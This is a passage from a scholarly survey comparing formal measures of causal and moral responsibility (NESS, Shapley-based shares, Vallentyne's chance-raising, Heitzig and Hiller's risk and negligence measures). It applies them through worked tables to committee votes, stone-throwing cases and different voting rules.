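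At 3 to 2, each U voter alone is such a group, and each gets 1/3. At 4 to 1, the groups are the six pairs of U voters, and each U voter gets 1/4. At 5 to 0, the groups are the ten sets of three voters, and each voter gets 1/5. Halpern's later revision of the theory of actual causation, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), picks out the same groups in these votes. When we test for a cause, it lets us hold other facts at their actual values but not change them, so at 4 to 1 no single U vote is a cause, but any two together are.

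| Degree for each U voter | 3–2 | 4–1 | 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NESS test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Baier and colleagues | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

In all of these, a member who voted for A gets 0.

Baier and colleagues work through a similar case, a vote of 7 to 4, but they give each of the seven winning voters a share of 1/4 when it should be 1/7. They correctly identify the responsible groups as the pairs among those seven, since two of them would have had to switch to change the result. However, the paper's own rule makes the shares add up to 1, and seven shares of 1/4 add up to 1.75.

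The last two rows of the table agree because both methods divide a total of 1 and treat voters in the same position alike, and any method that does both would give these numbers. The methods can diverge only when voters are unequal, as in Braham and van Hees's example, where member 1 can pass the proposal alone and the others can pass it without her only with three votes. After a unanimous vote, the proposal would have failed only if member 1 and at least two of the others had switched. If the members switch in a random order, member 1 completes such a group whenever she comes third or later, so her Shapley share is 3/5 and the other four divide the rest.

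| After a unanimous vote | Member 1 | Each of members 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Braham and van Hees | 11/23 (0.48) | 3/23 (0.13) |
| Baier and colleagues | 3/5 (0.60) | 1/10 (0.10) |

The first row shows the problem with looking only at the shortest route. Every member was two changes away from being decisive, so all five get the same degree, although member 1's position was much stronger. One possible reply is that Chockler and Halpern's number, unlike a Shapley share, is meant for comparing one case with another, as Baier and colleagues acknowledge.

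Choosing between 0.48 and 0.60 is harder. Baier and colleagues say they chose the Shapley value because it is familiar and standard. Braham and van Hees reject it because they object to additivity, one of its axioms, which concerns what happens to players' values when two games are merged. They argue that merging two situations can produce an entirely different causal structure, so there is no reason to expect contributions in the merged case to follow from those in the separate ones. This criticism of the axiom is fair, but it does not show that 0.48 is right. Both methods put member 1 well ahead of the others, and it would be rash to rely on more than that ranking.

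Baier and colleagues hold strategies fixed rather than acts, which makes a difference when people respond to each other. Suppose the ballot is open. Members 1 and 2 vote for U, member 3 votes for A, then member 4 votes for U, and member 5 copies whatever member 4 does. U passes by 4 to 1. Member 4 could have changed the result alone, because member 5 would have followed her. Without member 4, changing the result would have taken two of members 1, 2 and 5. The shares are now 1/2 for member 4 and 1/6 for each of the other U voters. In Baier and colleagues' own example, a bystander at an accident fails to help, and so does another who would have helped if the first had. The first gets the larger share for failing to set an example.

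It seems right that leading others should add to a member's responsibility. But member 5 has lowered her own share from 1/4 to 1/6 by choosing to let someone else decide for her, which is not a good reason to hold her less responsible. The calculation also requires us to know what she would have done if member 4 had voted for A, which may be impossible to establish after a real vote.

Baier and colleagues also define a strategic version of backward responsibility, which counts a group only if it knew enough at the time to be sure of avoiding the harm. In a secret ballot, these are the same groups of three as for forward responsibility, so every member, including one who voted for A, has a share of 1/5 whatever the result. Although the strategic version looks back at a harm that has happened, it still measures the power to prevent it.

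Engineers can use the same kind of division to find errors in a system. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* starts from a run of a computing system that ended in failure and divides responsibility among the system's possible states. At each state on the failed run, the method deletes every possible next step except the one the system took. It then restores the deleted steps for a group of states and checks whether the system could have avoided the failure. The Shapley value turns the results into shares. An optimistic version assumes that the steps taken at states off the failed run would have helped to avoid the failure, and in this version only states on the run can have a positive share. The method has helped to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory. Because a program state makes no choices, its share indicates where a repair might work but does not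 imply blame.

### What happens when more people join in

All the graded measures give a U voter a lower degree when another member joins her. When the vote goes from 3–2 to 4–1, her degree falls from 1 to 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and from 1/3 to 1/4 on the other two. A member can therefore lower her degree just by persuading a colleague to vote with her, although most people would think that persuading him made things worse. The measures miss this because they depend only on the votes. To account for it, we would have to include the persuasion as a separate act.

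The measures differ when every participant is necessary. If U needed all five votes and got them, Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns each member 1, the same as for someone who had imposed U alone. The shares are 1/5 each, which seems to understate a necessary contribution, just as the shares understated the power of a veto.

Braham and van Hees reply that shares of causation must add up to 1 but that responsibility need not, so a person with a partial share of the cause may still bear full responsibility for the result. This answers the objection, but it makes the shares less useful for determining how responsible a person is.

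American law often holds a defendant fully responsible for an injury even when another wrongdoer also caused it. This is a standard principle of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and that either rock would have broken it. Their measure gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each, but if Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy, not just $50.

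### The stone that arrived first

In the original version of that story, Suzy's rock gets there first, and most people would say that she broke the bottle and Billy did not. But the bottle would have survived only if neither had thrown. Baier and colleagues therefore find a single responsible group, the two of them together, and assign each a responsibility of 1/2.

The NESS test also has trouble here. Halpern illustrates this with a case that Wright discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look like a sufficient set for Pamela's death, and the poisoning was necessary to that set, so Claire seems to have caused the death. Wright answers that the set also needs Pamela to be alive when the poison takes effect, which she was not. Halpern replies that the first two events are sufficient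 without that addition, because either Pamela is alive when the poison takes effect and it kills her, or she is already dead. Wright is surely correct that Claire did not cause the death, but to reach that verdict we must understand "sufficient" as "sufficient by way of the poison's working". That requires knowing how the poison kills, and the test's simple wording includes no rule for using such knowledge.

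Halpern and Pearl build the knowledge into a model. A crude model records only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, and it makes both throws causes. A better one also records whose rock hits, and specifies that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's does not hit first. Suzy's throw passes their test for a cause, because the bottle's breaking would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Billy's throw too. But the bottle must also still break in that case when we restore any of the actual facts along the path from Billy's throw to the broken glass. One of those facts is that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we restore it while Suzy is not throwing, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw is not a cause and his degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we allow a case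 in which Billy throws perfectly and still misses.

Baier and colleagues object that this puts all the responsibility on Suzy because of something nobody chose. Billy decided to throw his rock but did not decide that it would arrive second. They ask us to replace the children with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, neither knowing about the other. We would hold both responsible, even if one bullet arrives first.

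Most people would agree about the assassins, but their case mainly concerns blame. Both tried to kill and both would have succeeded, so we may think equally badly of them and still say that only one killed the victim. Criminal law commonly makes this distinction between murder and attempted murder. If we want to know what each person contributed to the death, it matters which bullet killed the victim, whether or not anyone chose which one would.

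The dispute does not arise when a chair counts all the ballots together, because no vote arrives first. It does arise if the members vote aloud in turn and the chair declares U passed at the third vote, before calling on members 4 and 5, who would both have voted for U. Baier and colleagues' definition holds strategies fixed, and members 1, 4 and 5 could together have defeated U by planning to vote for A. Members 4 and 5 therefore get 1/5 each, the same as the three whose votes passed it. The NESS test and Chockler and Halpern's measure assign members 4 and 5 no responsibility, since they cast no vote. That is clearly the right answer about contribution, whatever we think of their readiness to vote for U.

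## Measures based on probability and risk

In the votes examined so far, the ballots settle whether the harm occurs, but many acts only make a harm more or less likely. Suppose the automated health adviser chooses a treatment with a 55% risk of death over one with a 10% risk, and the patient dies. The but-for test gives no clear answer, because the patient might also have died under the other treatment. But the choice raised the risk of death by 45 percentage points, and some authors measure responsibility by that increase.

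### Raising the chance of an outcome

In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne (2010) holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that their choice raised its objective chance and they knew that it did. If it is going to rain in a minute whatever anyone does, a person who opens an umbrella is not responsible for the rain, because it was already certain. A person who punctures a sound tyre is more responsible for the flat than one who punctures a tyre in very poor condition. Both made a flat certain, but the tyre in poor condition was already more likely to go flat.

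Vallentyne measures responsibility by how much a choice raises the probability of the outcome from its level just before the choice. That level already reflects how likely the person was to make the choice. Suppose the committee has split two and two, and the last member is 90% likely to vote for U. If she does, she raises the probability of U from 90% to 100%, so her degree of responsibility is 0.1. A more scrupulous member who was only 10% likely to vote for U would get 0.9 for the same vote, though most people would not consider her nine times as responsible.

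Vallentyne replies that people's initial dispositions are a matter of luck and that responsibility builds up over many choices. Suppose someone wins a prize by pressing the larger of two buttons 32 times in a row, and is 90% disposed to do so each time. At the start she had only about a 3% chance of winning. Each press raises that chance a little, and together they raise it to 100%. This answers the objection if the committee member's own earlier choices made her callous, but not if she was callous from the start.

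When two gunmen shoot the same victim, their responsibility depends on when each decided to fire, not on whose bullet arrives first. If one decides first, the death is already certain when the other decides, so only the first is responsible for it. If they decide at the same moment, and each had a 1% chance of firing, each raises the chance of death from 1.99% to 100%. Both are then almost fully responsible. Vallentyne does not consider this double counting, because we are not supposed to add the two figures.

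Heitzig and Hiller adopt Vallentyne's idea that responsibility for an outcome is a matter of raising its probability, but they reject his baseline. Their framework assigns no probabilities to anyone's choices, including the agent's own, so a callous disposition is no excuse. They instead compare what a person did with what she could have done.

### Chance and ambiguity on the tree

Heitzig and Hiller's decision tree has decision nodes, where people choose, chance nodes, where each branch has a known probability, and ambiguity nodes, where the probabilities are unknown. As before, the decisions of people outside the group count as ambiguity.

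If we know a probability only within limits, we can combine ambiguity nodes with chance nodes. *Measures of individual and groupwise ex-post and ex-ante responsibility* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2019), an early talk on the project, gives an example based on IPCC reports. High emissions lead to more than 2°C of warming with a probability between 66% and 100%, and low emissions with a probability between 0% and 33%. In the tree, an ambiguity node leads to chance nodes with these extreme values. Humanity's choice may then change the probability by as little as 33 percentage points or as much as 100, and Heitzig and Hiller use the larger figure. If scientists found that the two uncertainties were linked, some combinations would be ruled out and the figure might be lower.

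Let $\ell(v,\sigma,\zeta)$ be the probability of the harm, starting from point $v$, if the group follows strategy $\sigma$ and scenario $\zeta$ holds. This is an ordinary probability because the strategy and the scenario determine everything except the outcomes at chance nodes. Let $v_a$ be the point that action $a$ leads to.

Heitzig and Hiller use strict causation as a benchmark. It gives a group a score of 1 if one of the group's choices made a previously uncertain harm certain, and 0 otherwise. This benchmark has no forward version.

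### Four pairs of measures

Each of the four backward measures assigns a value to every choice the group made on the way to the outcome and adds up these values. The matching forward measures apply at a point where the group still has to choose.

The measure closest to strict causation uses the guaranteed likelihood of the harm. This is the probability that would remain if everyone acted as well as possible from then on and every unknown turned out well:

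$$\gamma(v)=\min_{\sigma}\min_{\zeta}\ell(v,\sigma,\zeta)$$

Backward responsibility is the total amount by which the group's choices raised this minimum. Forward responsibility is the largest rise that any available action would cause:

$$R_b=\sum_{(v,a)}\bigl[\gamma(v_a)-\gamma(v)\bigr],\qquad R_f(v)=\max_a\bigl[\gamma(v_a)-\gamma(v)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over the points $v$ where the group chose and the actions $a$ that it took there.

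The worst-case measure assumes that other people will act as harmfully as they can and that every unknown will turn out badly. It uses the lowest probability of harm that the group could still guarantee by following its best plan:

$$\mu(v)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\zeta}\ell(v,\sigma,\zeta)$$

$$R_b=\sum_{(v,a)}\bigl[\mu(v_a)-\mu(v)\bigr],\qquad R_f(v)=\max_a\bigl[\mu(v_a)-\mu(v)\bigr]$$

From here on, the scenarios cover every point that the agent cannot tell apart from $v$, and $\mu(v_a)$ is the worst value that action $a$ could lead to from any of these points. The guaranteed likelihood uses only the point where the agent actually is, regardless of what she knows.

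The risk measure takes the scenarios one at a time. In each, it finds the lowest probability of harm that the group could achieve, and then how far the chosen action raised it. This rise is the shortfall, and the risk taken is the largest shortfall in any scenario:

$$\omega(v,\zeta)=\min_{\sigma}\ell(v,\sigma,\zeta),\qquad \rho(v,a)=\max_{\zeta}\bigl[\omega(v_a,\zeta)-\omega(v,\zeta)\bigr]$$

$$R_b=\sum_{(v,a)}\rho(v,a),\qquad R_f(v)=\max_{\zeta}\bigl[\max_{\sigma}\ell(v,\sigma,\zeta)-\min_{\sigma}\ell(v,\sigma,\zeta)\bigr]$$

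The forward measure is the group's maximum influence. It is the largest difference, within a single scenario, between the probability of harm under the group's worst strategy and the probability under its best.

Sometimes every option is risky. In an example from Heitzig and Hiller's talk, a goalkeeper facing a penalty has to dive left or right without knowing where the ball will go. Either dive would be wrong if the ball went the other way, so the risk measure makes him fully responsible whichever way he dives, even if he saves the penalty. The negligence measure corrects this by subtracting the smallest risk that the agent could have taken:

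$$R_b=\sum_{(v,a)}\bigl[\rho(v,a)-\min_b\rho(v,b)\bigr],\qquad R_f(v)=\max_a\rho(v,a)-\min_b\rho(v,b)$$

The goalkeeper then gets 0 for either dive.

Hiller and colleagues describe a case in which the measures give different results. A driverless car approaches a deer. If the car swerves, it has a known probability of avoiding a crash, say 80%. If it keeps straight, it crashes only if the deer stays where it is, and nobody can say how likely that is.

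| | Swerving | Keeping straight | Forward responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 0 | 0 | – |
| Guaranteed likelihood | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Negligence | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Swerving makes a 20% chance of a crash unavoidable. Keeping straight doesn't make any chance of a crash unavoidable, because the deer may move, so the guaranteed-likelihood measure counts only against swerving. If the deer stays, which is the worst case, keeping straight raises the probability of a crash from 20% to 100%. The risk measure counts the danger of both choices, and the negligence measure subtracts the 0.2 risk that the car could not avoid. Under strict causation, the car gets 0 even if it hits the deer, because its choice alone never made a crash certain.

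The guaranteed-likelihood measure assigns no responsibility for an action whenever someone or something might still prevent the harm. This is hard to accept in the case of a driver who keeps going straight at a deer in the road. Heitzig and Hiller mention a similar case from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in which a group orders one of its members to do something that he would not do without the order. He can still refuse, so the order does not guarantee that he will act, and this measure assigns responsibility only to him. The worst-case, risk and negligence measures also assign responsibility to the group, which seems right.

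All these measures also assume that a percentage point counts the same anywhere on the scale. In the talk, Heitzig and Hiller discuss a doctor who chooses a cheap treatment over an expensive one, raising the risk of death from 1% to 3% or from 97% to 99%. Both are increases of 2 points, but the first triples the risk, while the second hardly changes it proportionally. They consider using the logarithm of the odds, which would still treat these two cases alike but would count each about fourteen times as heavily as a rise from 49% to 51%. The 2020 paper uses simple differences, which are at least easy to interpret.

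### The unloaded gun and the broken window

Heitzig and Hiller test the measures on two cases. In one, a person can shoot at a prisoner but does not know whether the gun is loaded. In the other, she can throw a stone at a window but does not know whether someone else's stone has already broken it. The table gives her backward responsibility if she acts. If she does nothing, every measure gives 0.

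| | Shoots, gun loaded | Shoots, gun unloaded | Throws, window whole | Throws, window already broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guaranteed likelihood | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the gun is loaded, the prisoner lives if she does not shoot and dies if she does, so every measure gives 1. If it is unloaded, the guaranteed likelihood of a death is 0 both before and after she pulls the trigger. The worst-case measure still gives 1, because as far as she knew, shooting could kill him, and she could have kept the worst-case probability at 0 by not shooting. The risk measure gives 1 because of the shortfall in the scenario where the gun is loaded. The negligence measure also gives 1, because not shooting carries no risk to subtract.

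In the window example, the worst case is that the other stone has already broken the window. The worst-case probability is therefore 1 before she decides, and her throw cannot raise it. The measure is 0 for her even when the window was intact and her stone broke it, so it cannot serve as a measure of contribution. The risk and negligence measures are 1 for her because, for all she knew, the window was intact and her throw would determine whether it broke.

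In both cases, her forward responsibility just before she acts equals the number in the table. On the guaranteed-likelihood measure, it therefore depends on whether the gun is loaded, which she cannot know.

The zeros for strict causation and guaranteed likelihood in the last column also depend on how we draw the tree. If neither person can see what the other does, the order in which we draw their decisions should not matter. But if both throw, these two measures give 1 to the person drawn first and 0 to the other. If we draw the five committee members voting for U one after another in a secret ballot, both measures assign all the responsibility to the third member.

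The risk measure has a related problem with known probabilities. In the talk, Heitzig and Hiller say that someone who knows the gun is loaded with probability $p$ should have a forward responsibility of $p$. Suppose a revolver has one bullet in its six chambers. If the tree places the chance event after the decision to shoot, the 2020 formulas give 1/6. But if the shooter spins the cylinder before deciding and the tree shows this, she faces decision points that she cannot tell apart. The formulas then leave out how likely each point is and give 1, although nothing important has changed.

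### Comparing the measures by axioms

Heitzig and Hiller also compare the measures by axioms, which are properties one might want a measure of responsibility to have. All their measures meet some basic axioms. For example, it does not matter who an agent is, or whether an uncertainty comes from another person's choice or from nature, and a group counts the same as a single agent who makes all its decisions. The last two of these conditions rule out dividing a group's responsibility equally among its members and counting groups as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure does. The next table shows the axioms on which the measures differ.

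| Axiom | Strict causation | Guaranteed likelihood | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two successive decisions by the same agent changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| It does not matter whether an unknown is settled before or after the choice | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A larger group is never less responsible than a smaller one within it | yes | yes | no | no | no |
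| Removing ambiguity never increases forward responsibility | – | no | no | yes | no |
| Without chance or ambiguity, some person or group is responsible for any avoidable harm | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Everyone has a way to avoid backward responsibility | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Forward responsibility never exceeds the backward responsibility one could incur | – | yes | yes | no | yes |
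| Forward responsibility is 1 if the window is whole | – | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Forward responsibility is 1 if the window is already broken | – | no | no | yes | yes |
| Throwing at the broken window gives 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shooting with the unloaded gun gives 1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

This follows the paper's table, but two of its entries are overstated. The formulas for strict causation and guaranteed likelihood give 1 for throwing at the broken window only if the tree places her decision before the other person's.

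Failing an axiom is sometimes acceptable. Suppose a former lifeguard sees a stranger having a heart attack. If he helps at once, the stranger will survive. If he hesitates, he can still decide to help, but it may be too late. He hesitates and then walks on. The risk measure assigns 1 to hesitating and 1 to walking on, for a total of 2. If we merge the two choices into one decision, the total is only 1. Heitzig and Hiller suggest that the higher total may be justified because he failed the stranger twice.

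The axiom about removing ambiguity is also open to doubt. Suppose a doctor has two drugs and does not know which one the patient is allergic to. The negligence measure gives her a forward responsibility of 0, because neither choice is better than the other. When she finds out, her responsibility rises to 1. That seems correct, since she can do something to prevent the reaction only once she knows. Heitzig and Hiller worry that she might therefore prefer not to find out.

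The axiom about larger groups conflicts with ignoring good luck. If one committee member votes for U and the other four vote for A, she has taken a risk of 1, because for all she knew her vote was decisive. But the committee, treated as a single decision-maker, has taken no risk, since four votes for A were certain to defeat U. The committee is therefore less responsible than one of its members. To avoid this, we would have to disregard her risk or hold the whole committee responsible for a harm it made sure to prevent.

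Heitzig and Hiller found no measure that meets every axiom, and Hiller and colleagues later proved that three of the axioms cannot all be met. The first requires that an act get the same value in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. The second gives an agent 1 for an act that makes a harm certain when any other act would have prevented it. The third requires that everyone have some way to avoid responsibility. Their proof uses two driverless cars that meet on a two-lane road, but the goalkeeper example shows the same conflict. If the ball goes left and he dives right, he lets in a goal that the other dive would have prevented, so diving right gets 1. If the ball goes right, diving left gets 1 for the same reason. Since he cannot tell which way the ball will go, each dive must get 1 in either case, and he has no way to avoid responsibility.

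Each measure must therefore fail to meet one of these demands. The guaranteed-likelihood measure treats situations differently even if the agent cannot tell them apart. The risk measure makes some responsibility unavoidable. The negligence measure gives less than 1 to some agents whose act made the harm certain. In the goalkeeper's case, the negligence measure gives the best answer, because he could not have chosen better with what he knew. However, if two cars each pick a lane at random and crash, it assigns no responsibility to either. If they could have signalled to each other, the tree should include that choice, and failing to signal can then count as negligent.

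### Leaving out beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Hiller's reason for excluding beliefs about other people is clearest in an example from the talk, a firing squad of $N$ soldiers, any one of whose shots would kill. A soldier might argue that each of the others will shoot with probability $p$, so her own shot matters only if all of them hold their fire. If we allowed this, her degree of responsibility would be

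$$(1-p)^{N-1}$$

With ten soldiers and $p=0.9$, that is one in a billion. The same is true of each soldier, although the prisoner is practically certain to die. If we treat the other soldiers' choices as ambiguous, her score is 1, because she has to consider the scenario in which nobody else shoots.

This blocks the excuse, but it also discards information that seems relevant. In another example from the talk, a man chooses whether to stab someone, whom a doctor would then treat. Regular treatment leaves a 1% risk of death and negligent treatment a 50% risk. The risk measure gives the man 0.5 for the stabbing even if doctors are almost never negligent and the victim gets regular treatment. The problem is clearer with a less blameworthy act, such as lending a kitchen knife to a neighbour who could not kill anyone without it. If the tree includes the possibility that he will use it to kill,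 lending it carries a risk of 1, the same as handing it to a man who is shouting threats.

Heitzig and Hiller could reply that whoever draws the tree should include only possibilities the agent could reasonably believe in. This would remove the murder from the quiet neighbour's tree. But the lender's responsibility then jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the murder becomes a reasonable possibility, however unlikely it remains. If the measure used probabilities, her responsibility could grow with the evidence that the neighbour was dangerous.

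Their argument from free will is also weak. People can choose freely and still be predictable, which is why insurers can estimate how many drivers will crash next year. Vallentyne, whose idea they build on, assumes that everyone's free choices have objective probabilities and calls the account a "non-starter" without them.

We also do not need the exclusion to reject the soldier's excuse after the execution. The NESS test counts her shot as a cause if it helped to kill the prisoner, however likely the others were to shoot. Before the execution, nobody has caused anything, so we cannot give that reply, and the excuse is stronger. Even then, her shot may be wrong for reasons that do not depend on her chance of changing the outcome. It seems better to answer her with those reasons than to ignore good evidence about other people in every case.

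### Risk without harm

The risk and negligence measures both equal 1 when someone shoots at a prisoner with an unloaded gun, even though the prisoner is unharmed. A critic can object that this value measures recklessness, and that nobody can be responsible for a death that did not happen.

The distinction between narrow and broad responsibility in *Responsibility and False Beliefs* (Vallentyne, 2011) supports the critic. Two people throw rocks at a window, each certain that hers will break it. One rock does, but the other is too fragile, which its thrower doesn't know. The two are equally responsible in the narrow sense, which depends only on what a person believes and intends. Broad responsibility connects people with what actually happens, so only the person whose rock broke the window is broadly responsible for breaking it.

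The risk measure measures neither broad nor narrow responsibility. Broad responsibility depends on whether the window broke, and the risk measure does not. It also differs from narrow responsibility because it depends on what the agent had to treat as possible. If she carelessly assumes that the gun is unloaded and shoots, she has no narrow responsibility for a death she did not expect, but her score on the risk measure is still 1.

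In the talk, Heitzig and Hiller try to answer the critic by distinguishing factual from counterfactual responsibility. If the prisoner dies, the person who shot is factually responsible, and if he lives, she is counterfactually responsible for his possible death. Her degree of responsibility is the same either way. This distinction works for the unloaded gun but not for the window. If someone throws a stone at a window that is already broken, the harm has occurred, so her full responsibility counts as factual even though her stone broke nothing. To apply the labels correctly, we need to know what her act caused as well as whether the harm occurred.

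Hiller and colleagues give a better answer in the later paper, which distinguishes raising the probability of a harm from causing it. The 2020 paper treated the first as an account of the second. But someone can raise the chance of a harm that then does not happen, or that something else causes first, and an act can cause a harm after making it less likely. If the health adviser chooses the treatment with a 10% risk because the others are more dangerous, and the patient dies from it, the treatment caused the death even though choosing it was the best way to prevent one. They therefore follow the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who calls raising the chance of a harm "an independent desert basis", alongside causation. The law does something similar when it punishes attempts.

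On this view, we should record the risk that a person took separately from what she caused:

| | Risk taken | Caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots with the unloaded gun | 1 | no |
| Throws at the broken window | 1 | no |
| Throws at the whole window | 1 | yes |
| Chooses the safest treatment, which kills the patient | 0 | yes |

A single number would have to treat some of these people alike even though they clearly differ. The second column matters for deciding who should pay for the window, and the person whose stone arrived too late owes nothing. She may still deserve as much blame as the person who broke the window, because she took the same risk.

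## How the voting rule changes each voter's degree of responsibility

We now apply all the backward measures to the same ballots. The table gives the degree of responsibility of one member who votes for U when the committee passes it by simple majority.

| Degree for one U voter | 3–2 | 4–1 | 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Abizadeh and Vetta's recursive measure | 1 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
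| Braham and van Hees | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Baier and colleagues, causal | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Baier and colleagues, strategic | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Vallentyne, if each member was equally likely to vote either way | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| NESS test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict causation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

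In the first five rows, the U voter's degree falls as the majority grows. It falls in the first three because her vote is further from being decisive, and in the next two, which are shares, because more U voters divide a total of 1.

In the other rows, the size of the majority makes no difference. The strategic shares depend only on which groups could have guaranteed that U failed. On Vallentyne's measure, U has an even chance of passing before a voter casts her vote. Her vote for U raises that chance by 3/16, to 11/16, which is the probability that at least two of the other four also vote for it. Her risk is 1 because the other four might have split evenly. Her risk would have been 0 if she had voted for A, so her negligence is also 1.

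The last three rows are 0 because one vote out of five can neither guarantee U nor rule it out. For strict causation and guaranteed likelihood, the 0 depends on placing her vote first in the tree, as Heitzig and Hiller do.

The NESS test and the risk measure agree in all three columns, but they differ if U fails. A member who voted for U then scores 0 on the NESS test but still scores 1 on the risk measure.

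### How many votes the harm needs

The simplest way to change the rule is to change the number of votes U needs. In the next table, all five members vote for U.

| After a 5–0 vote | U needs 1 vote | U needs 3 votes | U needs 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Baier and colleagues, causal | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
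| Risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that U passes if everyone tosses a coin | 31/32 | 1/2 | 1/32 |

The risk measure is the same for all three rules, because under each one the others could vote in a way that makes her vote decisive. But a single careless member can cause the harm under the first rule, while it takes all five under the last, so the risk measure doesn't show which rule is safer.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility changes with the voting rule. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* (Engl, 2022) uses a version of it to study how to design a vote. In the paper, a company's board votes on a proposal that would benefit the shareholders, but each director gains privately if it fails. Afterwards, the shareholders can pay to reward or punish individual directors. Purely self-interested shareholders would not spend the money, so the directors would vote the proposal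 down under any rule. If the shareholders want to reward and punish directors according to their responsibility, the proposal can pass in equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Under majority voting, whether such an equilibrium exists depends on the size of the board. Engl finds that a consensus rule is better at making the proposal's passage the only equilibrium.

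Judging from the table, requiring consensus can help by raising each voter's degree of responsibility, provided that the harmful choice is the one that needs consensus. If the harm happens, each director who voted for it then has a degree of 1, compared with 1/3 after a unanimous vote under simple majority. If punishment is proportional to responsibility, she can expect three times as much punishment. But if the good proposal needs everyone's vote, a single director can block it, and if all five block it, each has a degree of only 1/5.

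### Drawing one ballot at random

Suppose instead that each member writes down an option and the chair draws one ballot at random to decide the outcome. Social choice theorists call this rule "random dictator" and use it mainly as a benchmark. If $k$ of the other four members write U, the chance that U wins is $k/5$ when the fifth member writes A and $(k+1)/5$ when she writes U. Voting for U therefore raises its chance by 1/5 in every scenario, so her degree of responsibility is 1/5 under the guaranteed-likelihood, worst-case, risk and negligence measures.

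A group that casts $u$ of the $N$ votes for U gets $u/N$ on the same four measures. This rule is one of the few under which degrees of responsibility add up, and the total for the whole committee equals the probability that U wins. Strict causation gives 0 unless everyone votes for U, because otherwise another result is still possible. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that a measure based on certainty has little practical use when chance plays a large part.

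Each member's contribution looks quite different once the chair has drawn a ballot for U. The member who cast that ballot passes the but-for test, because A would have won if she had written A. The other U voters took the same risk, but their votes did not cause U to win.

The lower degrees of responsibility under the random draw are not a reason to prefer it. Suppose one member votes for U and four vote for A. Under simple majority, she has taken a risk of 1, but U fails. If the chair instead draws one ballot at random, her risk is only 1/5, but U has a 20% chance of winning. With a million voters, a lone U voter's risk is still 1 under majority rule and only one in a million under the random draw, even though a lone vote for U can bring about the harm only under the random draw.

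### Several acceptable options

When there are two acceptable options, A and B, a member who wants to stop U may not know which to support. The next table shows how this affects one committee member under different voting rules.

| Rule | Risk of voting for U | Lowest risk of any ballot | Negligence of voting for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, ties go to U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plurality, ties settled by lot | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
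| Approval voting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unanimous compromise or random ballot | 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

Under plurality, each member votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose one member votes for A while two others vote for U and two for B. U and B tie, and U wins if ties go to U. If she had voted for B, U would have lost 3 to 2, so her vote for A carries a risk of 1. A vote for B carries the same risk, because the others might have split evenly between U and A. Since every ballot carries the same risk, the negligence measure is 0 however she votes.

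Heitzig and Hiller generalise this to any group that is well short of a majority. They consider it a major problem that the risk measure assigns such a group full responsibility however it votes, and they present the negligence measure as allowing for a possible excuse. They also say that ties are settled by lot. This matters for a single voter because choosing the wrong acceptable option can then raise U's chance only from 0 to 1/2. Voting for U can still raise it from 0 to 1, so half of that risk counts as negligent. For larger groups, their result still holds.

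The excuse is a good one for somebody who guessed wrongly between A and B, but not for somebody who voted for U. When ties go to U, the negligence measure assigns both voters the same degree of negligence, even though a vote for A is never worse than a vote for U at stopping U and is sometimes better. Heitzig and Hiller say that their measure counts a choice as negligent whenever another choice dominates it in this way, but their result for plurality is a counterexample. The measure is based only on the largest risk each ballot carries, and here those risks are equal. To fix this, we could compare the ballots scenario by scenario and call a ballot negligent if another one does at least as well in every scenario and better in some.

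Approval voting lets each member vote for as many options as she likes, so she can cast a ballot with no risk by approving both A and B and leaving out U. A member who approves only U has a risk and a negligence of 1. If a member approves only A, and the others split evenly between U and B, she has failed to give B the vote that would have defeated U. She cannot excuse this by saying that she had to choose between A and B, as she could under plurality.

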